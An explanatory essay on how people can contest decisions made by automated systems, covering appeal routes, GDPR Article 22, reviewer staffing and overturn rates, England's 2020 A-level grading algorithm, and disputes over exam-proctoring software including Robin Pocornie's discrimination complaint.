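# Contesting and appealing decisions shaped by AI where oversight capacity is weak

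## What it takes to contest a decision

Schools, banks, employers, welfare offices and insurers use computer systems to make part of many decisions about people. Some of these systems are machine-learning models fitted to past data. Others are plain statistical formulas, or programs that stop a payment when they find a person's record in a database. An adverse decision refuses, reduces or removes something the person wanted or had, such as a grade, a loan, a job or a monthly grant. Some adverse decisions are wrong, and the usual remedy is an appeal, a request that someone with the power to change the decision review it.

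Automation makes appeals harder to run. A program can issue a million decisions for little more than the cost of issuing a thousand, while each appeal still takes staff time. People can question a caseworker about a mistaken decision but can't cross-examine a program, which is one reason Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues for a right to test such systems. A legislature can create a right of appeal at little expense, but the school or welfare office that has to honour it may lack the staff, skills, data or independent supervision to review decisions properly.

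### Where a dispute can go

The nearest place to contest a decision is the bank or agency that made it, which can carry out an internal review, ideally through a different member of staff. An appeal to a tribunal goes to an independent panel, less formal than a court, which usually hears the facts afresh and can often replace the original decision with its own. A complaint to an ombudsman or a regulator starts an investigation. Ombudsmen mostly examine whether an organisation treated somebody properly, and many can only recommend a remedy. Regulators enforce a body of law, so a data protection authority may fine a lender for misusing data without getting the complainant a loan. Court orders are binding, but judges who review a public body often consider only whether it acted lawfully, and send an unlawful decision back to the same office to decide again. The names and powers of these bodies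 vary a good deal between countries.

For *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller read 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that most envisaged people challenging algorithms through these same channels. For public bodies, the Law Council of Australia proposed internal review, then an independent regulator, then the courts. Several submissions favoured internal review because the organisation that runs a system is best placed to reverse its result, though Adobe warned that small businesses would struggle to staff it. Courts are independent, but they are slow and expensive, and people who cannot pay depend on overworked legal aid offices. Universities and companies wrote most of the submissions, so the sample includes few of the people whom such decisions harm most, as the researchers acknowledge.

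In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) expect most disputes over algorithmic decisions to end in negotiation between the person and the organisation, without going to court. But people can't always contest a decision with the organisation. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users about the removal of their posts. Some platforms had no review at all, and many of the 230 users who appealed found no instructions for doing so or never got an answer.

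### Contestation and recourse

Take a woman whose bank refuses her a loan. A model scored her application, and the bank's letter tells her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Researchers call a statement of this kind a counterfactual explanation: it describes what would have had to be different in her data for the result to change. If she accepts the refusal as fair, the letter is useful. She can look for better-paid work and apply again next year. In the technical literature this is recourse, changing one's own situation so that a future decision comes out differently. (In law and in ordinary speech "recourse" means any remedy at all, including compensation, which causes endless confusion.)

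Now suppose her file lists an unpaid court debt that belongs to another woman of the same name. She wants the bank to delete the debt, rerun the application it refused last month and lend her the money. This is contestation, which means arguing that a past decision was wrong and that the organisation should reverse it. The sentence about the $5,000 is still true of the model, but it doesn't help her because it doesn't mention the debt. It might even lead her to earn $5,000 that she didn't need.

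Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by time, because recourse aims at a future decision and contestation at a past one. They add that in contestation the burden of spotting the error falls on the person affected, who usually has the least information. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the person believes the decision is correct, as someone seeking recourse does and someone contesting it does not. The two distinctions nearly always give the same result, and the second explains why help with recourse can be useless to someone who thinks the decision was wrong.

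A person can contest a decision because the data was wrong, because the system never considered relevant evidence, or because the program applied the wrong rule. For missing evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who answers an accusation of cheating with early drafts and a version history. Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes wrong rules in CBMS, Colorado's welfare system, which used coded rules and no machine learning. CBMS required welfare workers to enter whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", although no federal or state policy called for the question. It also broke federal and state law by applying income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. An applicant whom CBMS turned down could not tell whether her file contained a wrong fact or a programmer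 had accidentally created the rule that excluded her.

### What an appeal needs in order to correct an error

To contest a decision, a person first has to know that it was made. Citron found that automated benefit systems in California and Texas had ended people's payments without prior notice. She also found that a matching program had wrongly listed some parents as owing child support, and that they never heard of the supposed debt. Under American constitutional law, a notice should explain what is at issue, what evidence the government has and how the agency decides, so a letter that reads only "your benefit has ended" is inadequate.

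The reasons must also be usable, as well as true and clear. In Stewart's example, a person receives a letter that gives a risk score of 0.73. She understands the letter but has no way to check the score. A usable reason states the fact, the rule and the threshold, so that she knows what she would have to disprove. To produce such reasons, Citron proposes an audit trail, which records every fact and rule the program applied to reach its result and who entered each fact. An audit trail costs money to build but very little per case afterwards. CBMS and the Texas system had none, so even the agencies' own staff would have had trouble reconstructing how a refusal was reached.

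People contesting a decision also need the right to add evidence. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that if the legal test for disability benefits is "medical necessity", an applicant must be able to show it through facts that the program has no field for. Without that right, the appeal can only confirm that the program worked as designed.

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries, of which 120 had reached an outcome. Claimants who had obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those who had obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly accounts for the gap. The sample includes regulators' consent decrees, large settlements and formal findings, which are victories by definition, and regulators can usually compel evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart also coded claimants as having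 partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system, and people with specific claims tend to win anyway. The 93% therefore partly reflects how the cases were selected and coded. Evidence also does not help claimants when the law recognises no wrong. Six of the eight who lost despite having evidence had sued online platforms, which American law shields from liability for much of what they host and remove.

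The reviewer matters as much as the evidence. A reviewer needs the authority to depart from the system's result, but Citron worries that many who have it won't use it. People tend to trust a computer's output over contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. The usual rules against partial judges don't cover this bias because they apply to personal ties to one of the parties. Citron suggests training hearing officers in how such systems fail, and requiring them to write down which computer-generated findings they relied on and why.

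Even a sceptical reviewer needs a source of information other than the system's own. In the loan example, an honest and careful bank employee who reopens the file will see an unpaid court debt recorded there. To find the mistake, she has to check another source, such as the court's own record with the debtor's date of birth. This requirement is easy to overlook because, from the outside, a review without an independent source looks the same as one that works.

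Finally, the remedy has to arrive in time to help. A grade corrected in November does little for a student who needed it for a university place that began in September. Stewart lists as a separate failure the challenge that succeeds but changes nothing, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake and leaves the record as it was. One way to deal with delay is to decide in advance who bears the loss while a case is pending. Citron recounts that American courts, following the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, require a hearing before an agency ends Medicaid benefits. If the hearing takes six months, the agency keeps paying until then. Where payment stops before the review, someone who may have no other income goes without it for those six months.

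### Rights to contest, and the wording of Article 22

A law can secure these conditions more or less precisely. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions alongside the system-wide regulation its lawmakers tend to propose. It sorts contestation schemes along two axes. The first runs from rules, whose content the law fixes in advance, to standards, whose content somebody works out afterwards. The second runs from procedure, such as a right to a hearing, to substantive rights, such as a right to a refund if certain facts hold. For example, "answer within 30 days and keep paying meanwhile" is a procedural rule, while "provide a fair process" is a standard. The first axis probably matters most where supervision is weak. Anyone can check whether an organisation met a 30-day limit, but somebody with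 the time and standing must decide what a standard requires, and if there is no such person, the organisation decides for itself.

The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which took effect in May 2018. Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated assessment of someone's traits or behaviour.

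Under paragraph 2, the right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, paragraph 3 requires the organisation to take suitable measures to protect the person, including at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

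Article 22 of the GDPR covers "solely" automated decisions, meaning those with no meaningful human involvement. Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, information and time to reach a different result, and uses them. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a 2026 survey of European rulings, concludes that rubber-stamping does not qualify, so an organisation could not escape the article just by having a clerk approve whatever the system produces. The EU's top court reads paragraph 1 as a prohibition, which means it applies without anyone having to invoke it.

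Paragraph 3 also does not cover decisions authorised by law, which is the basis a welfare agency will usually rely on. Claimants then depend on whatever safeguards that law contains. Where paragraph 3 does apply, it gives a right to contest but sets no deadline, does not require the reviewer to consult anything beyond the system's output, and leaves open what happens to the loan or the job in the meantime. According to Lyons and colleagues, official guidance points to an internal review but does not specify how the organisation should carry it out. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, the right to contest is mostly a standard, with a short procedural minimum.

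The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission has proposed to stop framing the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions, which the digital rights network EDRi (2026) opposes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, and in mid-November the GDPR amendments were still only plans, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, the running coverage by the German news site netzpolitik.org. Britain has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

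### What oversight capacity costs

Oversight capacity is the staff, skills, data access, money and independence available to check decisions and correct them. To estimate the staff needed, suppose an agency's system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, 100,000 of them are adverse, and people appeal one in ten of those. At two hours each, the 10,000 appeals take 20,000 hours. A reviewer who works 220 days of seven and a half hours has 1,650 hours a year, so the agency needs about 12 reviewers working only on appeals.

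Twelve salaries may be a small expense for an agency of that size, but suppose it has only two reviewers. Together they have 3,300 hours a year, or 20 minutes per appeal. In 20 minutes a reviewer can read the file that the system used, but probably cannot find out whether the file is right. If they take two hours per appeal, they will finish 1,650 in a year, and the first year's appeals alone will take them six years. The agency could instead make appeals harder to lodge, which would reduce the reviewers' workload but leave wrong decisions uncorrected.

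Better notice and clearer reasons should lead more people to appeal. If half of the people with adverse decisions appealed, the agency would need about 61 reviewers, so an understaffed institution has a motive to keep its letters vague.

Reviewers' hours are also a crude measure of oversight capacity. A reviewer adds very little, however long she works, if she can't access the court's debt records or if she reports to the manager who bought the system.

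Correcting an error at its source can take much less work than fixing it one appeal at a time. When 3,000 of the 10,000 appeals come from the same programming mistake, correcting the program once saves 6,000 hours a year, the work of three or four reviewers. Citron argues that American law overlooks this saving. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, judges decide how much procedure a person should get by weighing what she stands to lose and the likely benefit of the extra procedure against its cost to the government. Suppose it costs $40,000 to have an expert examine a welfare program's software, and one claimant has lost benefits of $3,000 a year. Under this test, she would not get the expert. But if the same fault has cut off 2,000 people, $6 million a year is at stake, and applying the corrected code to all of them costs almost nothing extra. Citron points out that judges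 who weigh one case at a time count the full cost but only a small part of the benefit.

That argument depends on somebody noticing that the 3,000 appeals have a common cause. Individuals can't see it, and two reviewers with 20 minutes per file probably won't either. This is one reason several of the Australian submissions called for independent oversight and regular audits alongside appeals, so that the burden would not rest entirely on the people the system had harmed.

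### Reading an overturn rate

The figure outsiders most often get to see is the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. If reviewers overturn 80% of appealed refusals, it does not follow that 80% of all refusals are wrong.

Let *a* be the share of adverse decisions that people appeal and *o* the share of those appeals that succeed, and assume for now that every appeal reaches the correct outcome. Then a share *a* × *o* of all adverse decisions is wrong and a share *a* × (1 − *o*) is right. Nobody has reviewed the remaining share, 1 − *a*, so anywhere from none to all of those decisions could be wrong. The wrong share of all adverse decisions therefore lies between *a* × *o* and *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*).

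With *a* = 0.1 and *o* = 0.8, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. In the agency above, reviewers have found 8,000 refusals wrong and upheld 2,000, and 90,000 remain unexamined. The width of the range is 1 − *a*, whatever the overturn rate, so when few people appeal, even a high overturn rate leaves the total number of errors very uncertain.

We can apply an 80% overturn rate on appeal to all refusals only if the people who appealed resemble those who did not, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, which would make the unexamined refusals sounder than the appealed ones. But appealing also takes time, literacy, confidence and sometimes money, and the people who lack these may be the ones whose records are least reliable. The overturn rate alone can't show which effect is larger, and the answer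 will depend on the system.

With a modest amount of extra work, an agency can estimate how many of all its refusals are wrong. Suppose it draws 400 of the unappealed refusals at random, gives each the same two-hour review as an appeal and finds 20% of them wrong. The estimate for all refusals is then the 8% already found wrong on appeal plus 20% of the 90% that were not appealed, or 26%, give or take three or four percentage points. The reviews take 800 hours, about half of one reviewer's year.

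This all assumes that appeals are decided correctly, and often they may not be. According to an essay in Psyche, adding human review to even a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes, so some reversals will themselves be errors. Some organisations may also concede appeals because fighting them costs more than paying. Reviewers can uphold wrong decisions too. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 appealed refusals are wrong, but reviewers consult only the database that caused the refusals and catch one error in eight. They overturn 1,000 decisions, and the agency can truthfully announce that its reviewers upheld 90% of the decisions appealed.

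## England's 2020 A-level grades

Most English students who want to go to university take A-levels at 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and university offers usually depend on them. On 18 March 2020 the government announced that schools would close because of the coronavirus pandemic and that the summer's exams would not take place. The four exam boards, which normally set and mark the papers, had to issue grades without exams. Ofqual, their regulator, designed the method for awarding them.

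Ofqual had not wanted to use calculated grades. In September 2020 its chair, Roger Taylor, gave evidence to MPs for the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). He said Ofqual had advised the government to hold exams with students spaced apart, or failing that to delay them, with calculated grades as the third option. His colleague Julie Swan said Ofqual had warned ministers on 16 March that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for every student would be "challenging, if not impossible". Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, chose calculated grades anyway, and wanted the spread of grades to be similar to that of earlier years.

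### What the teachers sent in

For each student in each subject, teachers submitted the grade the student would most likely have got in the exam. They also ranked the students who shared a grade. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research shows teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their results.

Teachers submitted higher A-level grades in 2020 than students had received in 2019. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report published on results day, 13.9% of the submitted grades were A*, compared with 7.7% of actual grades in 2019. The share of grades that were A or A* was 37.7%, compared with 25.2% in 2019.

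Teachers can produce this inflation without exaggerating any student's ability. Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. A teacher asked for each student's most likely grade would give them all an A, but in a normal year about 200 would do worse in the exam and get a B. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how each student would do on a good day. To bring the total down in Taylor's example, Ofqual would have had to pick 200 of the 1,000 students to downgrade, with no record of which 200 would have got a B.

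### How the model worked

Ofqual's method was a statistical formula with no machine learning in it. For each subject at each school, it predicted what share of this year's students should get each grade or better:

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the school's own record, *q* and *p* are predictions for this year's and earlier students, and *r* is the share of students whose earlier exam results the boards could find. Ofqual's interim report gives the example of a school with 35 students in a subject, where the share who should get a B or better is calculated as follows.

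1. The boards look up the school's past results. For most A-levels they used 2017, 2018 and 2019, as Ofqual's *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* laid down. Of the school's 89 past students, 38 got a B or better, so *c* is 42.7%.
2. They build a national table for the subject. It divides students into ten groups by their average score at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, and gives the share of each group that went on to each A-level grade.
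3. They use the table to predict the results of the school's past students from their GCSE scores. If those students had done as well as similar students nationally, 38.3% would have got a B or better. This is *p*. The school beat it.
4. They do the same for this year's students and get 43.7%, which is *q*. This year's group is stronger, by 5.4 percentage points.
5. They check how many students have GCSE records at all. This year 31 of the 35 do, or 89%, which is lower than the share among past students, so *r* is 0.89. If nobody had a record, *r* would be zero and the school would simply get its old results again.
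6. The formula gives 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5%.
7. A share of 47.5% is 16.6 students out of 35, so the boards give a B or better to the 17 students whom the teachers ranked highest.

In the last step, the exam boards gave every student a notional mark, with 100 marks to each grade, and set national cut-offs so that the overall results matched a national prediction. A student close to a boundary could then move up or down a grade because of results at other schools.

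In a class of this size, the formula did not use the grades that teachers had submitted. A student's own GCSE scores had little effect, since they only helped to describe the group. Her rank was the only fact about her as an individual that affected her grade. The example also shows how a student could fail an exam she never sat. Four of the school's 89 past students had got a U, and the formula put 96.9% of this year's students, or 34 of them, at an E or better. The student ranked 35th got a U, whatever grade her teachers had given her.

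### The best student at a school without an A*

At a hypothetical school, nobody has got an A* in chemistry for three years, and about one student in eight gets an A. The school has 25 chemistry students this year, all with GCSE records. They resemble the earlier students except for one girl, who is far better than anyone the school has taught recently. Her GCSE scores put her in the highest of the ten national groups, while the school's best student usually comes from the third highest. Her teachers give her an A* and rank her top.

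In the national table of Ofqual's example, 36.1% of the highest group got an A*, against 2.8% of the third. Having her in the class adds a third of an A* to the number expected this year, or 1.3% of a class of 25. The school's own record adds nothing, so the predicted share of A*s is 1.3%. Under Ofqual's rounding rule, the top-ranked student got the grade only if the predicted share came to at least half a student, or 2% of this class, so she gets an A.

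With that table, the school-level formula could not give a single outstanding student an A* if the school had none on its record and her classmates were like their predecessors. Whatever the class size, one student from the highest group can add at most 0.361 of a student to the prediction, and the rule needs 0.5. With an equally strong classmate, she would have got the A*. Otherwise, she could get it only at the national step at the end. Her notional mark would have been about 595 and an A* started at 600, so a slightly lower national cut-off would have given her the grade.

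Ofqual knew about students like her. According to its research director, Michelle Meadows, checks before results day flagged about 0.2% of results as potentially anomalous, which would be some 1,400 A-level grades. Ofqual considered extra rules to correct them in advance, but its lawyers advised that any such rule would be arbitrary, and it left these students to the appeals process.

### Small classes and who gained from them

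Past results predict very little about a class of four. For small classes Ofqual therefore fell back on the teachers' grades, using an average *H* of this year's entry *n* and the number of past students *m*:

*H* = 1 / (0.5/*n* + 0.5/*m*)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the smaller of the two numbers. If *H* was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the formula alone set the school's distribution. In between, the boards blended the two. A school with 6 students in 2020 and 18 over the three earlier years had an *H* of 9, so the teachers' grades got 60% of the weight and the formula got 40%. A class of ten with ten students in each earlier year already had an *H* of 15, so one MP's description of this as a rule for classes under 15 was inaccurate.

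Teachers' grades were generally high, so students in small classes had an advantage. Ofqual expected this and could have offset it nationally by lowering everyone else's grades. It chose not to, because that would have penalised students in large classes for the generous grades given to students in small ones.

The advantage varied widely by subject and type of school. The formula alone decided the grade distribution at 71% of the schools that entered students for maths, but at only 2% of those that entered them for German. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of grades at A or above rose by 0.8 percentage points in maths and by 13.3 points in German. The share of these grades rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at independent schools, which charge fees, but only from 20.5% to 20.8% at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often enter large numbers of students for each subject.

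Taylor replied that the model had reduced the advantage of private schools. This can also be true, because he was comparing the final grades with the grades teachers had submitted, while the figures above compare them with 2019. But a student at a large college would compare her treatment with that of a student in a class of four, whose teachers' grades the boards had not changed.

### How many grades fell, and how accurate they were

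The exam boards issued 718,276 A-level grades. They lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, and about 25,000 fell by two or more.

Ofqual had compared about a dozen models on how well each would have predicted the 2019 results. The chosen model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, once Ofqual left out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. This is weaker than it looks, because giving every student a B would have been within one grade for 68% of the grades awarded in 2019. Exact matches were much less common. Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, put the accuracy at 60%, and Taylor said that roughly a third of students would have got a grade one higher or one lower in a real exam.

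Even those figures depend on the assumption that every school ranked its students correctly. Nobody knows how accurate the rankings were. Meadows conceded that they must have contained some errors but maintained that teachers are extremely good at ranking students.

Ofqual defended the accuracy of the 2020 grades by comparing it with that of ordinary marking. Examiners often disagree about essays, and the chance that ordinary marking gives a student the grade a senior examiner would have given is in about the same range. The comparison seems fair on the size of the error. But a student who suspects bad marking can normally ask for the script to be reviewed, and there were some 60,000 challenges to A-level marking in 2019. Students in 2020 had no exam script that could be reviewed.

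### An appeal without anything to appeal about

Ofqual consulted the public on appeals from 15 to 29 April and received 12,623 responses to its questionnaire. It announced its decisions on 22 May in *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020*. Only a school could appeal to an exam board. It could argue that the board had used the wrong data or had allocated or communicated the grades incorrectly. It could also appeal if it had clear evidence of a mistake in the data it had sent. A student who suspected a mistake could ask her school to check. If the school refused to appeal, she could challenge the refusal, but only before someone else at the school or someone it appointed. The boards could charge for appeals.

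A student could not dispute the teachers' grade or her rank. Ofqual mainly argued that a reviewer would have no common piece of work against which to judge the teachers' opinion. It also said that appeals would have to come before the boards ran the model, which would delay results by at least a month. Moving one student up the ranking would move another down, and that student would then need her own appeal. To argue about her rank, a student would also have to know who was ranked next to her, which raised confidentiality problems.

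The argument about the missing benchmark is the strongest of these, and I doubt anyone has answered it. The argument about the ranking is weaker, because Ofqual decided in the same document that a successful appeal must never lower the grade of a student who had not appealed. An appeal after results day could therefore have raised one student's grade without setting off a chain of other appeals, though grades overall would have been slightly higher.

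No one could appeal against the model either. Of those who answered the question about this ban, 46% opposed it and 26% supported it. Many schools wanted to show that their 2020 students were stronger than those of earlier years, and Ofqual considered what evidence they could use. Inspection reports cover whole schools and contain little about individual subjects. Many schools do not use standardised aptitude tests, so accepting the results would favour those that do. Schools also mentioned new teachers, mergers, and a Ramadan that overlapped less with the exam timetable, but Ofqual saw no way to prove what difference these had made. The one exception it promised to look into was for schools whose intake had changed a great deal.

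Ofqual likened the model to the grade boundaries that exam boards set every year, which students have never been able to appeal. The comparison is limited because a boundary is the same for every student who sat the paper, and each student has a mark that falls on one side of it. The model set a different grade distribution for each school, using the results of students who had already left.

The rules on information also made appealing harder. Schools had to keep the teachers' grades and rankings secret until results day. A student could then request her data, but the law on exam records gave schools and boards 40 days from results day to reply. For A-levels, that period ended on 22 September, five days after the 17 September deadline for appeals.

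For most disappointed students, the real remedy was to sit an exam in the autumn, which would have provided the independent evidence that an appeal lacked. But the results would come after the university year had begun, and Taylor told MPs that by July it was clear that there were no arrangements for late entry and that the autumn exams were no longer a reasonable alternative.

### August

On 6 August, a week before results day, Ofqual widened the grounds for appeal. A school could now argue that its past results were a poor guide to this year's students. According to Taylor, this covered a single student who stood out from the pattern, so the best chemist at the school without an A* would have had a case if her school made it for her. Ofqual was also working with the exam boards on a plan to contact such students on results day and tell them they probably had good grounds.

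Scotland dropped a similar approach after a public outcry, and on the same day Williamson decided that English students should be able to appeal using their results in mock exams, the practice papers that schools set during the year. Ofqual advised against this. Few students had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions, and most had taken various tests at different times. Students not attached to a school might have taken none.

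Ofqual nevertheless wrote rules for these appeals, agreed them with the education department, and published them at about 3pm on Saturday 15 August. The rules tied the outcome to the grade teachers had submitted. Every head teacher had already signed a declaration that this was the student's most likely grade, taking mocks into account, and Ofqual did not want heads to sign a second declaration contradicting the first. Williamson telephoned that evening to say the rules did not match government policy. The board met at around 10pm, and Ofqual took the rules down.

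By then, Taylor said, it looked as though 85% or 90% of students would slowly end up with their teachers' grades through mock appeals, while a few would miss out because they had no mock result. On Sunday evening Ofqual decided to abandon the model. On Monday 17 August, four days after the results, the government announced that students would get their teachers' grades, and anyone whose calculated grade was higher could keep it.

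### The claim under Article 22

Some students had meanwhile threatened to go to court. One of them, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, worked with the campaign group Foxglove and argued, among other things, that the model breached the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions. Ofqual answered that no automated decision-making took place because teachers and exam board staff had been involved in the grading. The government dropped the model before a judge could rule on this.

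Ofqual's answer is most convincing for the smallest classes, where the boards issued the grades that teachers had submitted. In large classes, teachers ranked their students, a formula they had not seen turned the ranking into grades, and they could not change the results afterwards. Senior examiners normally look at students' work before they settle the grade boundaries, but according to Ofqual's interim report there was no work to look at in 2020, so it is hard to see who could have carried out a meaningful human review. Courts later faced the question, in other cases, of whether a decision counts as human because people supplied the input to the calculation.

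### Ofqual's defence before Parliament

Taylor apologised to the committee on 2 September, but he defended the model. He thought the fundamental mistake was believing that the public would ever accept grades of this kind, and that a better algorithm would not have helped. Scotland had given teachers' grades more weight, as critics in England wanted, and Scottish students found the results no more acceptable.

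MPs raised concerns about bias. The education department had confirmed that the share of poorer students with a grade C or above was 10.42 percentage points lower in the final grades than in teachers' grades, compared with 8.34 points lower for richer students. Meadows answered that the final grade is what affects a student's life, and that the gaps between groups in the final grades were nearly the same as in earlier years. Both can be true, because if teachers had been more generous to poorer students, the model would lower those students' grades more and leave the old gap in place. This was consistent with Ofqual's aim of reproducing the results that exams would have given, including the effects of unequal schooling.

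Halfon quoted Sir Jon Coles, a critic of the model, who had asked what analysis Ofqual had done of strong students at weak schools. Meadows said Ofqual had done the analysis but not published it. In July the committee had also asked for the full model. Ofqual withheld the algebra and the definition of a small class until results day because some students could have used them to work out their grades early.

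Taylor was probably right that no formula could have identified which 200 of 1,000 students would have fallen short. His argument is less convincing for a student whose teachers, GCSE scores and mock exams all pointed to a similar grade, because a person with time to read that evidence could have weighed it.

### Reversal for everyone

Nobody had enough staff to review every student's case. If students had contested one in ten of the 281,000 lowered A-level grades, and each review had taken two hours, the boards would have needed about 300 full-time reviewers to finish within five weeks, the time they later allowed themselves for a first review. The general reversal took a few days. Students did not have to do anything or rely on their school to act for them, so the reversal also reached those who would never have appealed.

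But it corrected grades that were too low by making others too high. Ofqual's *Summary guidance on appeals, malpractice and maladministration complaints* (2020), issued on 26 August, acknowledges that students on average got higher grades than exams would have given them. The change also caused problems for other people. Taylor expected universities to need extra support for weaker entrants, and the following year's applicants to compete with students who had deferred their places. The exam board Pearson also reopened the grades of about 450,000 students on BTECs, which are vocational courses, and some waited until the end of August for a result.

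The reversal also disadvantaged students whose schools had graded cautiously. Ofqual had encouraged schools to check their grades against previous years' results. Schools that did so strictly submitted lower grades than others, expecting the model to bring down the more generous ones, and their own lower grades stood when the model was dropped. Under the August guidance, a school could not appeal on the grounds that others had been more generous, and comparing grades with past results did not count as a mistake. Julie Swan suggested to MPs that these students had not necessarily lost out, as an inflated grade might put someone on a course that was too hard for them. But a student could also have narrowly missed a university place that went to someone with a more optimistic teacher.

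Students still could not appeal against their teachers' judgement, which now largely determined their grades. Students with evidence of bias or carelessness could complain to their school and then to the exam board, which would treat the matter as possible malpractice. Apsana Begum, a London MP, reported that students in her constituency had decided not to go through the process because they did not think it was worthwhile.

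The official appeal statistics therefore show little about how many grades were wrong. Ofqual's *Background information for appeals for GCSE, AS, A level* (2020) describes them as counts of requests that schools had made to the four boards by 17 November, for GCSEs as well as A-levels. Malpractice cases are in a separate release. Ofqual rounded the numbers to the nearest five and warned against comparing them with earlier years. The success rate of these appeals measures how often schools that alleged an administrative error could prove it. The figures omit students whose teachers had underrated them and the much larger group whose grades were too high.

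### What changed afterwards

Taylor told the committee that if exams became impossible again, he would not want to fall back on teachers' grades. He preferred spare papers or online tests, so that students could influence their own results. In January 2021 the government cancelled that summer's exams too and used teachers' grades, this time without a formula to adjust them.

In 2021, teachers had to base each grade on work the student had done, and schools had to tell students which pieces counted. A student could ask the school for a review and then require it to send an appeal to the exam board. The student could argue that the grade, or the choice of work behind it, was an unreasonable exercise of academic judgement, an argument the 2020 rules did not allow. The grade could also go down as a result.

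Exams returned in 2022. Ofqual has since advised schools to collect some of their students' work under exam-like conditions each year, so that teachers could grade it and reviewers could read it if exams were cancelled again.

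## Disputes over online exam proctoring and AI-writing detectors

During the pandemic, many university students sat exams at home while software monitored them for signs of cheating. From 2023, universities also began to run essays through detectors that estimate whether AI wrote them. Both kinds of program flag suspected cheating, and the university may then give the student a zero or dismiss the case. To contest a flag, a student usually needs evidence that did not come from the program.

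### What proctoring software records

Proctoring software runs on the student's computer. It can check her identity, block web browsing and send the university a report afterwards. In the simplest arrangement, a person watches and listens to her through the webcam and microphone. Other systems record video, sound and the screen and keep an activity log for someone to check later, as Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues explain in *From data subjects to data suspects*.

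Automated systems analyse the data themselves. A face detector typically scores regions of each image by how closely they resemble a face. If more than a few seconds pass without any region scoring above a threshold, the program records that the student is missing, and if two regions score above it, the program records a second person. Other parts of the program estimate where the student is looking, check whether the room is too loud, or look for unusual typing. The program flags events that exceed a limit, and some products combine the flags into a "cheating score".

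All these events can have innocent causes. People look at the ceiling when they think. A disabled student may use dictation software, and someone caring for a relative may have to answer a call from the next room.

Usually the lecturer or a trained proctor watches the flagged recording and decides whether it shows cheating, though some products can end the exam automatically. Giannopoulou and colleagues collected eight European data protection decisions on exam proctoring, none of which involved a fully automated decision, but they doubt that the human review is always meaningful, because students and staff had little information about how the program calculated its score or how an examiner should check it. They argue that Article 22 of the GDPR should apply where nobody really reviews the flags.

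Regulators and courts disagreed about whether universities could use flagging at all. Italy's data protection authority found one flagging system unlawful in 2021. Courts in Amsterdam accepted another, and put the burden on the student council to show that other ways of holding the exams would have been better.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black student, took a master's in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020–21. The university used the proctoring program Proctorio, which looked for a face in the webcam image before it let students see the exam questions. Pocornie often got the message "face not found" or "room too dark". Several times the program shut her out in the middle of an exam and she had to log in again. She ended up taking exams with a lamp shining in her face. She complained about these problems, which took up time and caused her stress,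 though nobody had accused her of cheating.

The university's student ombudsman did not want to deal with Pocornie's complaint, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color*. The university later responded that it could not establish an objective link between her skin colour and the software's performance. She then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body whose opinions are not binding.

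In discrimination law, a person who presents enough facts to suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the other side. Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software. According to the Institute's press release, reprinted as PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), the EU's top court lets people in that position rely on more general data. The Institute therefore combined both sides' agreement that the software had sometimes caused her trouble with academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin. In December 2022 it found that this was enough to presume discrimination, the first time anyone had established such a presumption about an algorithm, and gave the university ten weeks to prove otherwise.

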